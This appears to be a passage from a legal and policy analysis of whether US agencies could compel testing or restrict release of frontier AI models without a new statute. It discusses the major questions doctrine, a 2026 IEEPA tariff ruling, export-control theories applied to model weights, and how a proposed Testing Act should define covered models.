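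When a test result has legal consequences, Congress could let lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence, or let a judge examine it in private. The government should still build as much of its case as it can on public evidence. In the TikTok case, the government filed classified material, but the Supreme Court ruled in its favor without relying on that material. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and a way for Congress to override the decision.

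### Acting without a new statute

An agency has only the powers that Congress has given it, and the president can't give it more merely by citing national security. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. An executive order that imposed the Testing Act's rules would likewise need an existing law to authorize it.

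A law authorizing an agency to compel testing would have to be fairly clear. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an Obama-era climate rule for power plants because the EPA lacked "clear congressional authorization", as Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* recounts. Under this major questions doctrine, an agency can't claim a power of great economic and political importance based on vague or little-used language. A rule that held back every new frontier model would very likely be important enough for the doctrine to apply.

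In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), an emergency law the president had used to impose tariffs, doesn't authorize them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes", as quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court Just Struck Down Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs* (2026). He also rejected the argument that foreign affairs are exempt from the doctrine, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026).

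Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine in striking down Trump's tariffs (King, Farah and Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*). The three Democratic appointees reached the same result from the text of the law alone, so the case doesn't firmly establish that the doctrine applies to security laws. But it offers little reassurance to an agency claiming broad power under such a law, because all six justices refused to find a major power in an emergency law that didn't clearly grant it.

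IEEPA would be a poor basis for testing because it is aimed at foreign threats and foreign-owned property, and it exempts "informational materials". The Defense Production Act's survey power is better suited to demanding existing test results, but it does not clearly provide for government testing or a delay.

The government's best argument comes from export law, but it applies only to foreign access. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal framework behind the June letter to Anthropic plausible on its face. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Model weights fit most easily because they are the technology itself, but some outputs might also qualify.

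Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that export rules may not cover ordinary use of a model. A foreign customer in the United States who gets an answer from Fable never sees its underlying technology or source code, so Anthropic has arguably released neither. Commerce could respond that customers can copy a model's abilities from its answers. The essay's counterargument is that programmers can also reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a good reply, although copying a model from its answers may be much easier than reconstructing source code. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question for controlled technology, and the House passed it in January, according to Rozenshtein.

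Even a complete victory for Commerce on this point wouldn't give it the Testing Act's powers over access and domestic release.

A new statute would solve most of these problems, but Congress would still have to be specific about which models it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that the major questions doctrine makes it harder for agencies to update such definitions quickly. A 2024 ruling that ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law also makes this harder. If Congress wants the testers to be able to add a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it should put that power in the Testing Act and name the model abilities that would justify using it.
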